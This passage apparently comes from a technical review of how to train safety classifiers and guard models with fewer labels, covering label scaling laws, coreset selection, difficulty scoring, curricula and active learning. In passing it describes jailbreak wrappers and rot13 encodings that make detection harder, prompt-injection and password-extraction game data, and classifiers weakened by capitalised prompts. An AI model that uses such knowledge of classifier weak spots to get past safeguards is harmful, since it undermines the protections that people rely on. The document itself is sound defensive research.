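The formula for predicting error from the number of labels is typically off by 0.025 to 0.045 across the six tasks, and it fits worst on prompt injection. On both prompt injection and general harm, the measured error falls more gradually than the formula predicts, and on general harm the curve also flattens later. Adding a constant for the curve's steepness cut the formula's typical error from 0.045 to 0.015 on prompt injection and from 0.040 to 0.012 on general harm. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached an error of 0.10 on general harm with 920 labels, but needed about 19,000 to reach 0.05.

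The formulas are useful for forecasting, within limits. Wu and Wei fitted them to the smaller models in a family and predicted the error for the next size up. With the largest number of labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, but only 47% were over whole learning curves. When they fitted the formulas to runs with up to 100,000 labels and predicted the error at a million, 52% of the predictions for the all-layer probe were within 0.02.

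Wu and Wei also fitted the laws to the share of harmful examples missed at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, and the fit was about as good. The flattening is therefore not just a result of measuring with AUROC.

### The number depends on the task and the model

The number of labels needed depends on the classifier. The table shows how many labels the all-layer probe needed to reach an error of 0.15 on three sizes of Qwen2.5. "Not reached" means a million labels were not enough.

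| Task | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 3,200 | 330 | 36 |
| Prompt injection | 30,000 | 1,600 | 79 |
| Sycophancy | 210,000 | 1,400 | 440 |
| Truth | Not reached | 16,000 | 790 |
| Policy violation | Not reached | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| Jailbreak | Not reached | 61,000 | 1,400 |

An error of 0.15 is an AUROC of 0.85, which would be poor for a deployed classifier. But the minimal pairs are deliberately difficult, so the same probe would probably score higher on ordinary traffic.

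Jailbreaks needed far more labels than general harm, although the requests in the two datasets are mostly the same. On the 7-billion-parameter model, putting the requests in jailbreak wrappers raised the number of labels needed from 330 to 61,000. Some of the increase must come from encodings such as rot13, which replaces each letter with another. About one jailbreak example in five is encoded, so the words that determine its label don't appear in plain text. The largest model needed 20,000 labels to reach an error of 0.10 on jailbreaks, and the 7-billion-parameter model never reached it. A developer who uses plain requests to estimate how many labels to collect could badly underestimate the number needed for jailbreaks.

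The number of labels needed also depends on the family of the monitored model. At about 8 billion parameters, the halfway point on the truth dataset was about 140 labels for Qwen3.5, 440 for Google's Gemma-4 and 1,200 for Qwen2.5. These are all base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. When Wu and Wei ran last-token probes on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, the error was lower at every size, and the laws fitted to base models overestimated it by 0.084 on average. A developer should therefore fit the constants to the kind of model the probe will monitor.

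The better type of probe also depends on the number of labels. On the truth dataset, the last-token probe did better with few labels, by as much as 0.28 AUROC with 32 labels on the largest model. The all-layer probe overtook it at 10,000 labels on the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 on the smaller ones.

A larger model can need fewer labels. In one of Wu and Wei's examples, the laws predicted that reaching an error of 0.13 on the truth dataset would take 14,900 labels on the 7-billion-parameter model or 7,230 on the 14-billion-parameter one. Both options would use almost the same amount of computing, measured as parameters multiplied by labels. Wu and Wei tested 45 such choices in which one option clearly needed less computing, and the laws' predictions identified it in 33. Including the cost of paying people to write the labels would favour the larger model. But a team that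 has to monitor a particular model can't switch to a larger one.

### Wrappers and duplicates in the datasets

Wu and Wei varied the number of labels but not how repetitive they were, so their curves don't directly measure the value of diversity. But the labels they counted were already partly redundant. In the general harm dataset, about 184,000 distinct source requests produced 523,000 pairs, nearly three per request. The roughly 500 requests in AdvBench produced 2,035 pairs.

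Wrappers repeat far more often. The jailbreak dataset has 261: 257 templates from public sources and four encodings. In a training set of a million examples, each would occur about 3,800 times on average. The prompt injection dataset uses 65 surrounding texts, each of which would occur about 15,000 times. The fitted values of B therefore reflect any harm from this repetition, and a dataset with more varied requests and wrappers might need fewer labels than the laws predict.

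They deduplicated the source requests and treated two jailbreak templates as the same if their first 120 characters matched after normalising. But 1,184 harmful requests and 1,694 harmless ones still occurred more than once among the pairs used for prompt injection. They also rejected any training pair that shared a request with the held-out data, which removed only one pair.

The test sets vary in how different they are from the training data. For the truth dataset, Wu and Wei held out whole kinds of fact, so a probe tested on statements about who married whom was trained on no such statements. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, they held out pairs of requests, but the wrappers in the test set also occur in training, and two rewrites of one source request could be split between the two sets. The jailbreak curve therefore shows how many labels a probe needs to classify new requests in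 familiar wrappers. It could level off while the probe still missed jailbreaks in new wrappers.

### Do fine-tuned classifiers level off too?

The evidence on fine-tuned classifiers is thinner and more mixed. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a team at Anthropic fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku on subsets of its generated training data and measured how many jailbreaks the classifiers caught at a fixed false positive rate. Larger training sets improved detection substantially, and the team does not mention a point at which the gains stopped. The tests included 5,681 jailbreaks made with techniques the team had left out when generating training variations, so the curve is better evidence about unfamiliar attacks than Wu and Wei's jailbreak curve.

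Sharma and colleagues also varied the number of transformations used to generate training examples, such as translation, paraphrasing and different jailbreak techniques. Using a quarter of the usual amount of training text, they found that classifiers trained with more kinds of transformation generally caught more jailbreaks, so greater variety seems to have helped without a larger dataset. They warn that adding poor attack examples can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a model that has not been trained to refuse. They add that not all of their practical advice comes from controlled experiments.

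By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe stopped improving after about a quarter of its training data. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts had never been used to train a classifier, so the plateau also held for unfamiliar attackers.

One likely reason for the difference is that only fine-tuning can change the model's inner layers. The probe having too few weights is a less likely reason, because when Wu and Wei replaced the linear last-token probe with small neural networks, average AUROC changed by no more than 0.004 across 13 models. The two Anthropic studies also used different rules, models and test data, so they are not a controlled comparison of probes with fine-tuning.

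Other curves do flatten early. Sreedhar and colleagues' guard model, from the previous section, gained almost nothing beyond 5,000 examples. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the changes in a probe's score as a model reasons. When the classifier was trained on WildGuardMix and tested on Aegis, its AUROC rose steeply up to a few thousand examples and then stayed nearly level. Its input is only a series of scores from an already trained probe, so it has much less to learn than a classifier that starts from text.

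A classifier can also have serious weaknesses that a flat accuracy curve on familiar data doesn't show. Alderete and colleagues trained classifiers with about 400 million parameters each, which lost 8 to 23 percentage points of accuracy on prompts written in capitals. They warn that accuracy on familiar data doesn't measure how often a classifier flags harmless prompts that look harmful.

Repetition in a dataset can flatten a learning curve. For example, a dataset of 10,000 prompts might consist of 1,000 requests in ten versions each. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about 650 of the requests, and a sample of 5,000 would contain all but about one. Going from 5,000 prompts to 10,000 would then add almost no new requests, so the curve may level off even if the classifier could still learn from requests outside the dataset. To check whether it could, a developer can add a few hundred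 labelled prompts from a new source to the training data and test on a third source. If the error falls, the original dataset lacked variety and the classifier could still improve.

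## Can a smaller or better-ordered training set do as well as the whole?

Once a learning curve has flattened, a developer can drop many examples at random with little effect on performance. Choosing carefully which ones to drop might allow an even smaller training set, or even produce a better classifier. A coreset is a small subset chosen so that training on it approximates training on the whole dataset. The pruning rate is the share of examples left out, so a coreset of 1,000 prompts from a dataset of 10,000 has a pruning rate of 90%.

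The methods in this section start from labelled data, so they can reduce training time but not the cost of labelling. For a guard model, the time saved may be small. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a guard with 8 billion parameters on 127,544 examples in about 25 GPU-hours. A better reason to leave examples out is that some, such as mislabelled ones, make the classifier worse.

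### Covering the data

Coverage methods choose examples so that every prompt in the dataset has a similar prompt in the subset. Ozan Sener and Silvio Savarese used one of them, k-centre selection, in 2018 to choose images for labelling. It looks for the subset that minimises

maxᵢ minⱼ d(i, j)

where i runs over all the prompts, j runs over the chosen ones, and d is the distance between two embeddings. This is the distance from the worst-covered prompt to its nearest chosen prompt. Finding the best subset is too slow for a large dataset, so programs use a greedy method. They start with one prompt, then repeatedly add whichever prompt is farthest from all those chosen so far. The resulting distance is never more than twice the smallest possible.

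Facility location adds up how well the subset covers every prompt, instead of looking only at the worst case. With s as the similarity between two prompts, the score of a subset S is

F(S) = Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j)

The name comes from the problem of siting warehouses, where each customer uses the nearest one.

Six invented prompts illustrate the difference. To keep the arithmetic simple, each is a point on a line instead of an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. A, B and C (at 0, 1 and 2) are versions of one request, D and E (at 6 and 7) are versions of another, and F (at 13) is unlike the rest. The developer can keep three of the six.

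The greedy k-centre method starts with D, the prompt nearest the average position of 4.83. It then adds F, which is farthest from D at a distance of 7. Next it adds A, which is 6 from D, its nearest chosen prompt, and so farther from the chosen prompts than any other that remains. Every prompt is then within 2 of a chosen one. The best subset, B, D and F, would reduce that distance to 1.

For facility location, let the similarity be 10 minus the distance, or 0 if the distance is more than 10. The table shows how much each prompt would add to F(S) at each step.

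| Prompt | Position | Added to an empty subset | Added after C | Added after C and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 34 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 37 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 38 | Chosen | – |
| D | 6 | 37 | 11 | 1 |
| E | 7 | 35 | 12 | Chosen |
| F | 13 | 17 | 10 | 6 |

The greedy method chooses C, E and F, for a total of 56. The best possible total is 57.

The amounts never rise from left to right, because a prompt adds less when the subset already contains something similar. Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular. If a submodular score never falls as the subset grows, the greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total. A developer can also measure a prompt's redundancy by how little it adds to the subset. D adds 37 on its own but only 1 when the subset already contains C and E, and an exact copy of a chosen prompt adds nothing.

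If the subset can hold only two prompts, k-centre would keep D and F, while facility location would keep C and E. K-centre's tendency to select outliers is useful if F is a rare kind of attack, but it wastes half of the subset if F is garbled text.

Deduplication is still necessary with both methods. The facility location score sums over every row, so 100 copies of A would make A the first choice. Neither method uses labels, so either could drop one prompt from a minimal pair. Developers can partly prevent this by selecting harmful and harmless prompts separately, as Liu and Han (2026) did with image classes in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*

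### Scoring examples by difficulty

Other methods train a classifier first, then rank the examples by how hard they were to learn. Mariya Toneva and colleagues (2019) counted forgetting events, the times an example went from correctly to wrongly classified during training. They treated examples the network never learned as the most forgotten.

Mansheej Paul and colleagues (2021) proposed EL2N, the length of the error vector early in training:

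EL2N = ‖p − y‖

Here p lists the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for every other. With two labels, the EL2N score is √2 times the gap between the predicted probability and the label. That gap is also a factor in the gradient of the classifier's head, so a high EL2N score usually means a large gradient.

Dataset cartography, by Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), records the probability the model gives each example's correct label after every epoch, then takes the mean and standard deviation. The table applies all three methods to invented prompts.

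| Prompt | Probability of its label over five epochs | Mean | Standard deviation | Times forgotten | EL2N after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Ambiguous | 0.30, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Hard | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Never learned | 1.34 |

EL2N ranks the hard prompt above the ambiguous one, but cartography separates them by their standard deviations. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that ambiguous examples contributed most to accuracy on data from other sources, while hard ones were often labelling mistakes. Easy examples were still necessary for the model to learn at all.

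### Matching the gradient

Gradient matching aims directly at the purpose of a coreset. Training follows the sum of the examples' gradients, so a subset whose weighted gradients have nearly the same sum should train nearly the same classifier. CRAIG, by Baharan Mirzasoleiman and colleagues (2020), chooses examples j and weights γⱼ to keep this error small:

‖Σᵢ gᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼgⱼ‖

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i. If each example in the dataset is matched with its nearest chosen example, and γⱼ is the number matched with j, the error can't exceed

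Σᵢ minⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖

Minimising this limit is a facility location problem in which the distances are between gradients instead of embeddings.

Suppose the positions of the six prompts above are their gradients, which add up to 29. C represents three prompts, E two and F one, so the weighted sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × 7 + 13 = 33. The error is 4, which is also the limit. The subset gives a worse approximation without the right weights. For example, doubling all three gradients to make up for leaving out half the prompts gives 44, an error of 15.

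Unlike deduplication, CRAIG can keep one of k exact copies and give it a weight of k, which preserves the example's influence. This is useful if the copies reflect how often an attack occurs in real traffic, but harmful if they are an accident of merging datasets. CRAIG is also much less likely than k-centre to treat one half of a minimal pair as redundant, because the two halves have nearly opposite gradients.

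Comparing gradients within each class takes time that grows with the square of the class size, so Liu and Han left CRAIG out of their largest experiment. Gradients also change during training, so a subset that matches the full gradient at the start may not match it later.

### Why random selection is hard to beat

Ben Sorscher and colleagues (2022) showed that which examples a developer should keep depends on how many there are to start with. In their theory and in experiments on images, keeping the hard examples worked best when data was plentiful, and keeping the easy ones when it was scarce. A classifier with few examples still has to learn the rough direction of the boundary, which easy, typical examples show most clearly. Once it has learned that, more easy examples are redundant, and hard examples close to the boundary refine its position.

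At high pruning rates, difficulty scores can fail badly. Haizhong Zheng and colleagues (2023) explained this as a loss of coverage. Keeping only the hardest 10% leaves whole regions of ordinary examples with nothing to represent them, and those regions contain most of the test data. Their remedy, coverage-centric selection, works in three steps:

1. Discard a fixed share of the hardest examples, since many may have wrong labels.
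2. Divide the range of difficulty scores into bands of equal width.
3. Share the budget equally among the bands. If a band has fewer examples than its share, keep them all and divide the remainder among the other bands.

For instance, with a budget of 900 examples and three bands of 100, 2,000 and 7,900, the subset would contain all of the first band and 400 examples from each of the others.

A random sample keeps the dataset's proportions without any of this work. Chengcheng Guo, Bo Zhao and Yanbing Bai (2022) compared a dozen selection methods in one software library, DeepCore, and found that random selection was still a strong baseline. The survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) attributes this partly to redundancy, since a random part of a repetitive dataset often covers much of the whole. It adds that random selection tends to fall behind when more than 90%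 of the data is removed.

Liu and Han repeated the comparison with 11 methods on four image datasets and corrected nine errors in DeepCore's code. One error had reversed Herding, a method meant to keep the subset's average close to that of the whole dataset. Fixing it raised accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% when training on a tenth of CIFAR-10. Another had dropped CRAIG's weights, so earlier CRAIG results from this code may have tested only half of the method.

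Difficulty scores did worst on small subsets. With 5% of CIFAR-10, a network trained on the images with the highest EL2N scores reached 15% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. The worst of 30 random subsets reached 56%. Part of the gap came from scoring the images after a single epoch, but scores from epoch 20 still left EL2N at least 26 points behind. Forgetting counts often gave the best results when at least half of the data was kept, though the methods differed little at those sizes.

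Liu and Han also counted the time that selection takes. Nearly every method has to process the full dataset first, so choosing a smaller subset takes almost as long as choosing a larger one. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images, Herding beat random selection by 3.9 points when each kept 10% of the data. Random selection could have matched it with 14%, and in the time that Herding spent choosing, the network could have trained on 30%. At all 16 time budgets they tested, either random sampling or training on the full dataset did best.

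Selection can look better when comparisons ignore the time it takes. *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) compared labelled image subsets of equal size and found that its chosen subsets did significantly better than random ones, even at high pruning rates. A comparison that includes time is more useful to a developer who will train only once.

### Tests on text classifiers

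Results on images are only weak evidence about prompts. *Swift Cross-Dataset Pruning* (Nguyen and He, 2025) tested the same scores on DistilBERT, a small language model of the type that developers fine-tune into text classifiers. It also tested AUM, which measures how far the correct label's score exceeds the highest score of any other label. The table gives the results on six tasks after removing 70% of the training data, averaged over three runs. Grammar scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

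| Task and full training size | Random | EL2N | AUM | Forgetting | Coverage-centric | Word distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one text implies another (2,490) | 54.8 | 44.0 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 48.5 | 57.4 |
| Paraphrases (3,670) | 75.0 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| Grammar (8,550) | 36.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 36.9 | 43.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (67,300) | 89.5 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 89.9 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
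| Choosing what happens next (73,500) | 62.9 | 28.1 | 23.8 | 53.2 | 61.8 | 63.5 |
| Whether a passage answers a question (105,000) | 85.3 | 66.5 | 42.7 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 85.5 |

EL2N and AUM did worse than random selection on every task. On two binary tasks, AUM's accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. A likely explanation is that the hardest examples are those whose labels contradict the usual pattern, so a classifier trained only on them learns the pattern backwards.

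The scores did much better when Nguyen and He removed only 10% of the data. EL2N and AUM then beat random selection on five of the six tasks, by 0.4 to 4.2 points. Difficulty scores therefore seem suited to removing a little redundant data, not to building a small training set.

The last column shows Nguyen and He's own method. It represents each text by its words, giving rare words more weight, and measures how far the text lies from the centre of the dataset. For small subsets it keeps the most distant texts, and for larger ones it samples from bands of distance. This takes seconds, compared with about an hour for the methods that train a model first. It beat random selection on all six tasks, but by less than one point on four of them. On the smallest dataset, random selection did better with two of the four other language models they tried.

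These results carry over fairly well to fine-tuned prompt classifiers, but each test set came from the same source as its training data. A classifier trained on a coreset could therefore stay accurate on the test set even if the coreset had lost the few examples of a rare attack.

Random selection also works well for guard models. Sreedhar and colleagues' guard needed only 5,000 random examples from WildGuardMix, and they found much the same with Aegis 2.0. With that dataset, average F1 was 84.1 with 5,000 examples and 84.6 with all of them. On tests with policies that weren't in the training data, the scores were 85.9 and 86.1. A cleverer selection method could hardly improve on these results without beating the full dataset.

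### Why hard examples are often mislabelled

When a classifier has learned the task well, mislabelled prompts tend to have high loss because its predictions differ from their labels. Suppose 500 of 10,000 prompts are mislabelled, and the classifier predicts the true class for 95% of prompts, whether or not they are mislabelled. Its predictions will differ from the labels of 475 mislabelled prompts and 475 correctly labelled ones. Half of these high-loss prompts are therefore mislabelled, compared with 5% of the dataset. If the classifier were right 99% of the time, 84% of them would be mislabelled. As the classifier improves, more of its hardest examples are therefore unsuitable for training because their labels are wrong.

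This works only until the classifier memorises the wrong labels, so a developer should score examples early in training or with a model trained on other data.

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, tested the effect of removing unusual examples from safety data. They trained a classifier with 300 million parameters using a modified loss that puts these examples in a separate group, then deleted that group and trained again.

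| Test set | F1, original data | F1, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 82.9 | 86.7 |
| ToxicChat | 49.2 | 58.9 |
| HarmBench | 84.6 | 98.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 63.2 | 64.8 |

A smaller training set did better than the whole on all four tests here, but the gains may not all come from better recognition of harm. AUPR, which averages precision over all levels of recall and so doesn't depend on a threshold, rose on WildGuardMix but fell slightly on ToxicChat and OpenAI's dataset. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so a classifier that simply flags more prompts would also score higher there.

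A later experiment by Ilin and colleagues showed by accident that difficulty and wrong labels are closely connected. They trained a language model to write prompts with a given label and rewarded it when the classifier's loss was high. The model soon wrote harmful prompts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa, because a wrong label was the easiest way to get a high loss. F1 on ToxicChat fell from 57.2 to 47.0 after two rounds of this training.

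Test sets contain the same kind of mistake. Liu and colleagues had three people relabel the test examples where GuardReasoner's answer didn't match the original label. With the corrected labels, its average F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9. That gain probably overstates the number of mistakes, because the annotators could see GuardReasoner's answers and explanations, and they didn't review the examples where its answer matched the original label. The same corrections raised Llama Guard 3's score by only 0.9 points.

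A correctly labelled attack can also have a high loss if its kind is rare in the training data. Developers most need to keep these examples, but the loss alone doesn't distinguish them from mislabelled ones. Sending the examples with the highest loss to a reviewer is safer than deleting them all or training on them all.

### How developers of guard models use hard examples

Ilin and colleagues used two cut-offs to try to keep the useful hard examples and drop the mistakes. They trained the small classifier on a mixture of three datasets and calculated its loss on every training example. They then discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable outliers and kept the remaining examples whose loss was above the dataset's average.

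Together, the two cut-offs can leave few or no examples. If 80% of the examples had a loss of 0.05 and the other 20% had a loss of 2, the average would be 0.44, and discarding the top 20% would leave nothing above it. Losses after several epochs are often this uneven, so a developer who copies the rule should check how many examples remain.

Ilin and colleagues used the selected examples to fine-tune a larger language model rather than to train the small classifier directly. The larger model then wrote 10,000 new prompts for training the classifier. F1 rose from 81.8 to 84.8 on WildGuardMix and from 83.9 to 87.4 on HarmBench, but fell from 68.6 to 57.2 on ToxicChat. AUPR on ToxicChat rose from 73.7 to 78.3, so the classifier ranked prompts better there but flagged too many or too few at its threshold. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which was not among the three training sources, F1 rose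 by two points and AUPR by 4.7.

This is some evidence of better performance on unfamiliar data, but it doesn't show that choosing hard examples was the cause. The experiment didn't include a version of the larger model trained on randomly chosen examples, so the 10,000 extra prompts might have helped just as much if they had been picked at random.

Difficulty can also refer to wording. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, wanted harmful prompts that a program couldn't recognise from their vocabulary. They began with 161,430 harmful jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and a set of harmless prompts written in the same adversarial style. The filter worked in rounds:

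1. Divide the prompts into five parts.
2. Train a simple classifier on the words in four parts, giving rare words more weight, and score the fifth. Repeat until every part has scores.
3. Keep the half of the harmful prompts that the classifier separated least well from the harmless ones.

Scoring each part with a classifier trained on the others prevents memorised labels from affecting the result. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar prompts and removed repeats, which left a pool of 15,000. They then used three language models to judge whether each request was feasible, and 13,527 prompts remained.

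The filter is a stronger version of the one Tasawong and colleagues used for SEA-Guard, which deleted the 13% of examples with the most predictable labels. However, Zhang and colleagues used theirs to build a pool of test prompts, not a training set for a guard. The final pool was about 8% of the original, and difficulty scores have failed for other classifiers at such high pruning rates. A training set made only of these prompts would also contain few obviously harmful requests. The labels came from WildJailbreak without further checking, so a harmless prompt could pass the filter because its label was wrong. Adding some of these prompts to a random sample would be safer than training on them alone.

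*Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a way of sending uncertain prompts to human annotators. Three classifiers, trained on a tenth of WildGuardMix, scored the remaining prompts, and annotators received those whose average probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. These prompts are good candidates for review because the classifiers are unsure about them, but the range misses many plain labelling mistakes. For example, a prompt labelled harmless that gets a probability of 0.98 is probably mislabelled, yet it falls outside the range. Finding such mistakes requires comparing the probability with the existing label.

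### Does the order of examples matter?

A curriculum keeps the same examples but changes the order in which the model trains on them, usually from easy to hard. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named and formally defined the idea in 2009. In self-paced learning, which followed in 2010, the model's loss determines which examples are easy enough to use at each stage. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that the later surveys found learning can generally benefit from increasing difficulty.

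In 2021, Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur found a more limited benefit from ordering the training data. They trained image classifiers on examples ordered from easy to hard, from hard to easy, and at random. With normal training times and clean labels, the order made almost no difference. Starting with a small set and gradually enlarging it sometimes helped a little, but it helped just as much when the examples were in random order. Training on easy examples first had a real advantage when training was short or many labels were wrong.

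Both exceptions make sense. When training is short, starting with typical examples gives the classifier a rough boundary sooner. When labels are noisy, mislabelled examples look hard, so the classifier sees them only after it has learned the main pattern. Guard models meet both conditions to some extent, since developers often train them for only a few epochs and safety labels contain many mistakes. A curriculum is therefore worth testing on a guard model, though the experiments on images don't show that it would work.

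Recent results conflict on the best order for training examples. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) trained language models on written reasoning and found that easy-first training beat random order, while hard-first training was worst. An adaptive schedule did better than any fixed order. In an experiment in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), starting with the hardest examples gave the highest accuracy, but starting with the easiest gave better results on measures of fairness. Neither experiment is close to classifying prompts, although some guards also write out their reasoning.

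GuardReasoner has a simple form of easy-to-hard training. Liu and colleagues first trained it on all 127,544 examples, then had it answer each one several times with some randomness. An example counted as hard if the answers included both right and wrong verdicts. They found more hard examples with three other guards trained on different parts of the data. In the second stage, they used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The right answer was the preferred one, and its weight in the loss was

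α = 1 + Norm(wrong − right)

where "wrong" and "right" are the numbers of wrong and right answers and Norm scales their difference to between −0.2 and 0.2. The hardest example could therefore count at most 1.5 times as much as the easiest.

An example counted as hard only if the guard got it right at least once, since otherwise the guard had produced no correct answer to use. This probably excluded many mislabelled examples. The difficult examples that Sreedhar and colleagues repeated met a similar condition.

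The table shows the effect of the second stage. The overall average also includes tests on replies and on recognising refusals.

| Guard size | F1 on prompts, first stage only | F1 on prompts, both stages | Overall F1, first stage only | Overall F1, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 78.6 | 77.2 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| 3 billion | 80.0 | 80.8 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| 8 billion | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.3 | 84.0 |

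The second stage improved the overall average by 0.7 to 1.0 points, but the smallest guard got worse at classifying prompts. Hard examples found by several guards gave a better overall average than those found by one, perhaps because they were more varied. The ablation doesn't include a second stage on randomly chosen examples, so some of the gain could come from the extra training or the change of training method. It also doesn't include a run with the hard examples first, so the effect of the order remains unknown.

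Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) used a more explicit curriculum to train MrGuard, a guard for several languages. They started with English prompts from Aegis 2.0 and had a language model write versions in other languages, with local slang and references to local places and foods. To measure difficulty, they translated each version back into English and calculated its cosine similarity to the original. A similarity above 0.85 gave difficulty 0, one between 0.7 and 0.85 gave difficulty 1, and anything lower gave difficulty 2. The first epoch used only prompts of difficulty 0, the second added difficulty 1, and the third added difficulty 2.

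On five multilingual test sets, Yang and colleagues' guard had F1 scores between 90.9 and 98.2 in the languages used for training, and between 86.9 and 98.1 in other languages. GuardReasoner, the best overall of the earlier guards they tested, scored between 61.4 and 90.3 in those other languages. GuardReasoner was trained only on English, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the curriculum and how much from the multilingual data.

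Besides showing easy prompts earlier, this schedule gives them more weight, because the easiest can appear in three epochs and the hardest in only one. A low similarity after translation may also mean that the translation no longer makes the same request, so the original's label could be wrong for it. To isolate the effect of order, a developer could train two guards on the same prompts, each shown equally often, with one guard seeing them from easy to hard and the other in random order.

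## Which unlabelled prompts are worth an expert's time?

Active learning uses the current classifier to decide which unlabelled prompts people should label next, so unlike the methods in the previous section, it can save reviewers' time. It works as a loop:

1. Train a classifier on a small labelled set.
2. Score every prompt in a large unlabelled pool.
3. Choose a batch of prompts, usually those the classifier is least sure about.
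4. Ask people to label the batch.
5. Add the batch to the training set, retrain, and go back to step 2.

If p is the predicted probability of harm, a simple measure of uncertainty is

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 when the classifier is certain. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of comment moderation, uses this measure to decide which comments people should review. Many systems use entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which puts prompts in the same order when there are only two labels.

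Both measures assume a threshold of 0.5. The best threshold is C_fp / (C_fn + C_fp), where C_fp is the penalty for a false alarm and C_fn the penalty for a missed attack. If the penalty for a missed attack is nine times that for a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1. A new label is then most likely to change the verdict on prompts that score near 0.1, so those should go to reviewers.

### Why uncertainty alone picks near-duplicates

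*Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes one of the simplest versions of the loop. The researchers had over 270,000 prompts from a game in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a password. For each type of attack, they trained a logistic classifier on embeddings and used a tool to select the prompt closest to the classifier's decision boundary for labelling. They labelled 100 to 200 prompts per type.

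Choosing one prompt at a time is practical with a classifier that retrains in seconds. A guard model may take hours to retrain, so developers choose hundreds of prompts per round. Near-duplicates have similar vectors and get similar scores, so if the classifier is uncertain about one, it is uncertain about them all. Training on a label for the first would usually make it more certain about the others, but it doesn't retrain until the whole batch has labels.

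In this invented pool, a developer can afford three labels.

| Prompt | p | u | Similarity to A | u × (1 − similarity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Detective story about a flatmate's texts | 0.50 | 1.00 | – | Chosen first |
| B. Detective story about a manager's emails | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C. Detective story about a sister's diary | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| D. Question about tracking software on phones | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
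| E. Question about picking locks | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| F. Bomb request in an unfamiliar code | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| G. Soup recipe | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Selecting by uncertainty alone picks A, B and C, which all use the same wrapper. With a correlation of 0.8 between them, they are equivalent to only 1.15 independent prompts by Kish's formula.

Clustering can correct this. If the program groups A, B and C together and takes only the most uncertain prompt from each group, the three labels go to A, D and E. *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses this method.

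The last column shows a diversity term, which lowers a prompt's score if the prompt resembles one already in the batch. After A, E has the highest score. If D is no more similar to E than to A, D comes next, so the batch is the same as with clustering. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents a more general algorithm that balances diversity against usefulness, with a mathematical guarantee on the quality of the chosen subset.

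Choosing prompts only for diversity would waste labels on ones like the soup recipe, but it is useful at the start, when there is no trained classifier to measure uncertainty. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of online gender-based abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili, chose its first 50 to 100 texts per language by clustering. Later rounds combined uncertainty with diversity, for a total of about 1,000 texts per language.

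As in deduplication, clustering may group the two halves of a minimal pair, and the reviewer will then see only one of them.

The benefit of active learning depends partly on how repetitive the pool is. *Calpric* (2020), a project on labelling privacy policies, measured how many labels a classifier needed to reach an F1 of 0.85. Active learning saved the most labels in the categories where random selection needed the most, apparently because random selection kept drawing similar sentences. Removing near-duplicates from the pool and then sampling at random might therefore give some of the same benefit.

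### OpenAI's moderation system

Random sampling is especially wasteful when harmful prompts are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) found that 0.017% of sampled user prompts to OpenAI's models, or about one in 5,900, contained hateful threats.

In each round, their latest classifier scored a large random sample of production traffic, and three selectors chose prompts from it:

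- The first chose at random, so that some of the training data matched real traffic.
- The second chose at random from prompts that scored above a threshold for some category of harm.
- The third chose the prompts with scores closest to 0.5.

They then used metadata to weight the combined selection in proportion to the square root of the sample count. Under such a rule, a group with 100 times as many prompts as another gets only ten times the weight, which limits how far one source can dominate. Selecting for diversity directly needed too much computing, so they didn't try it.

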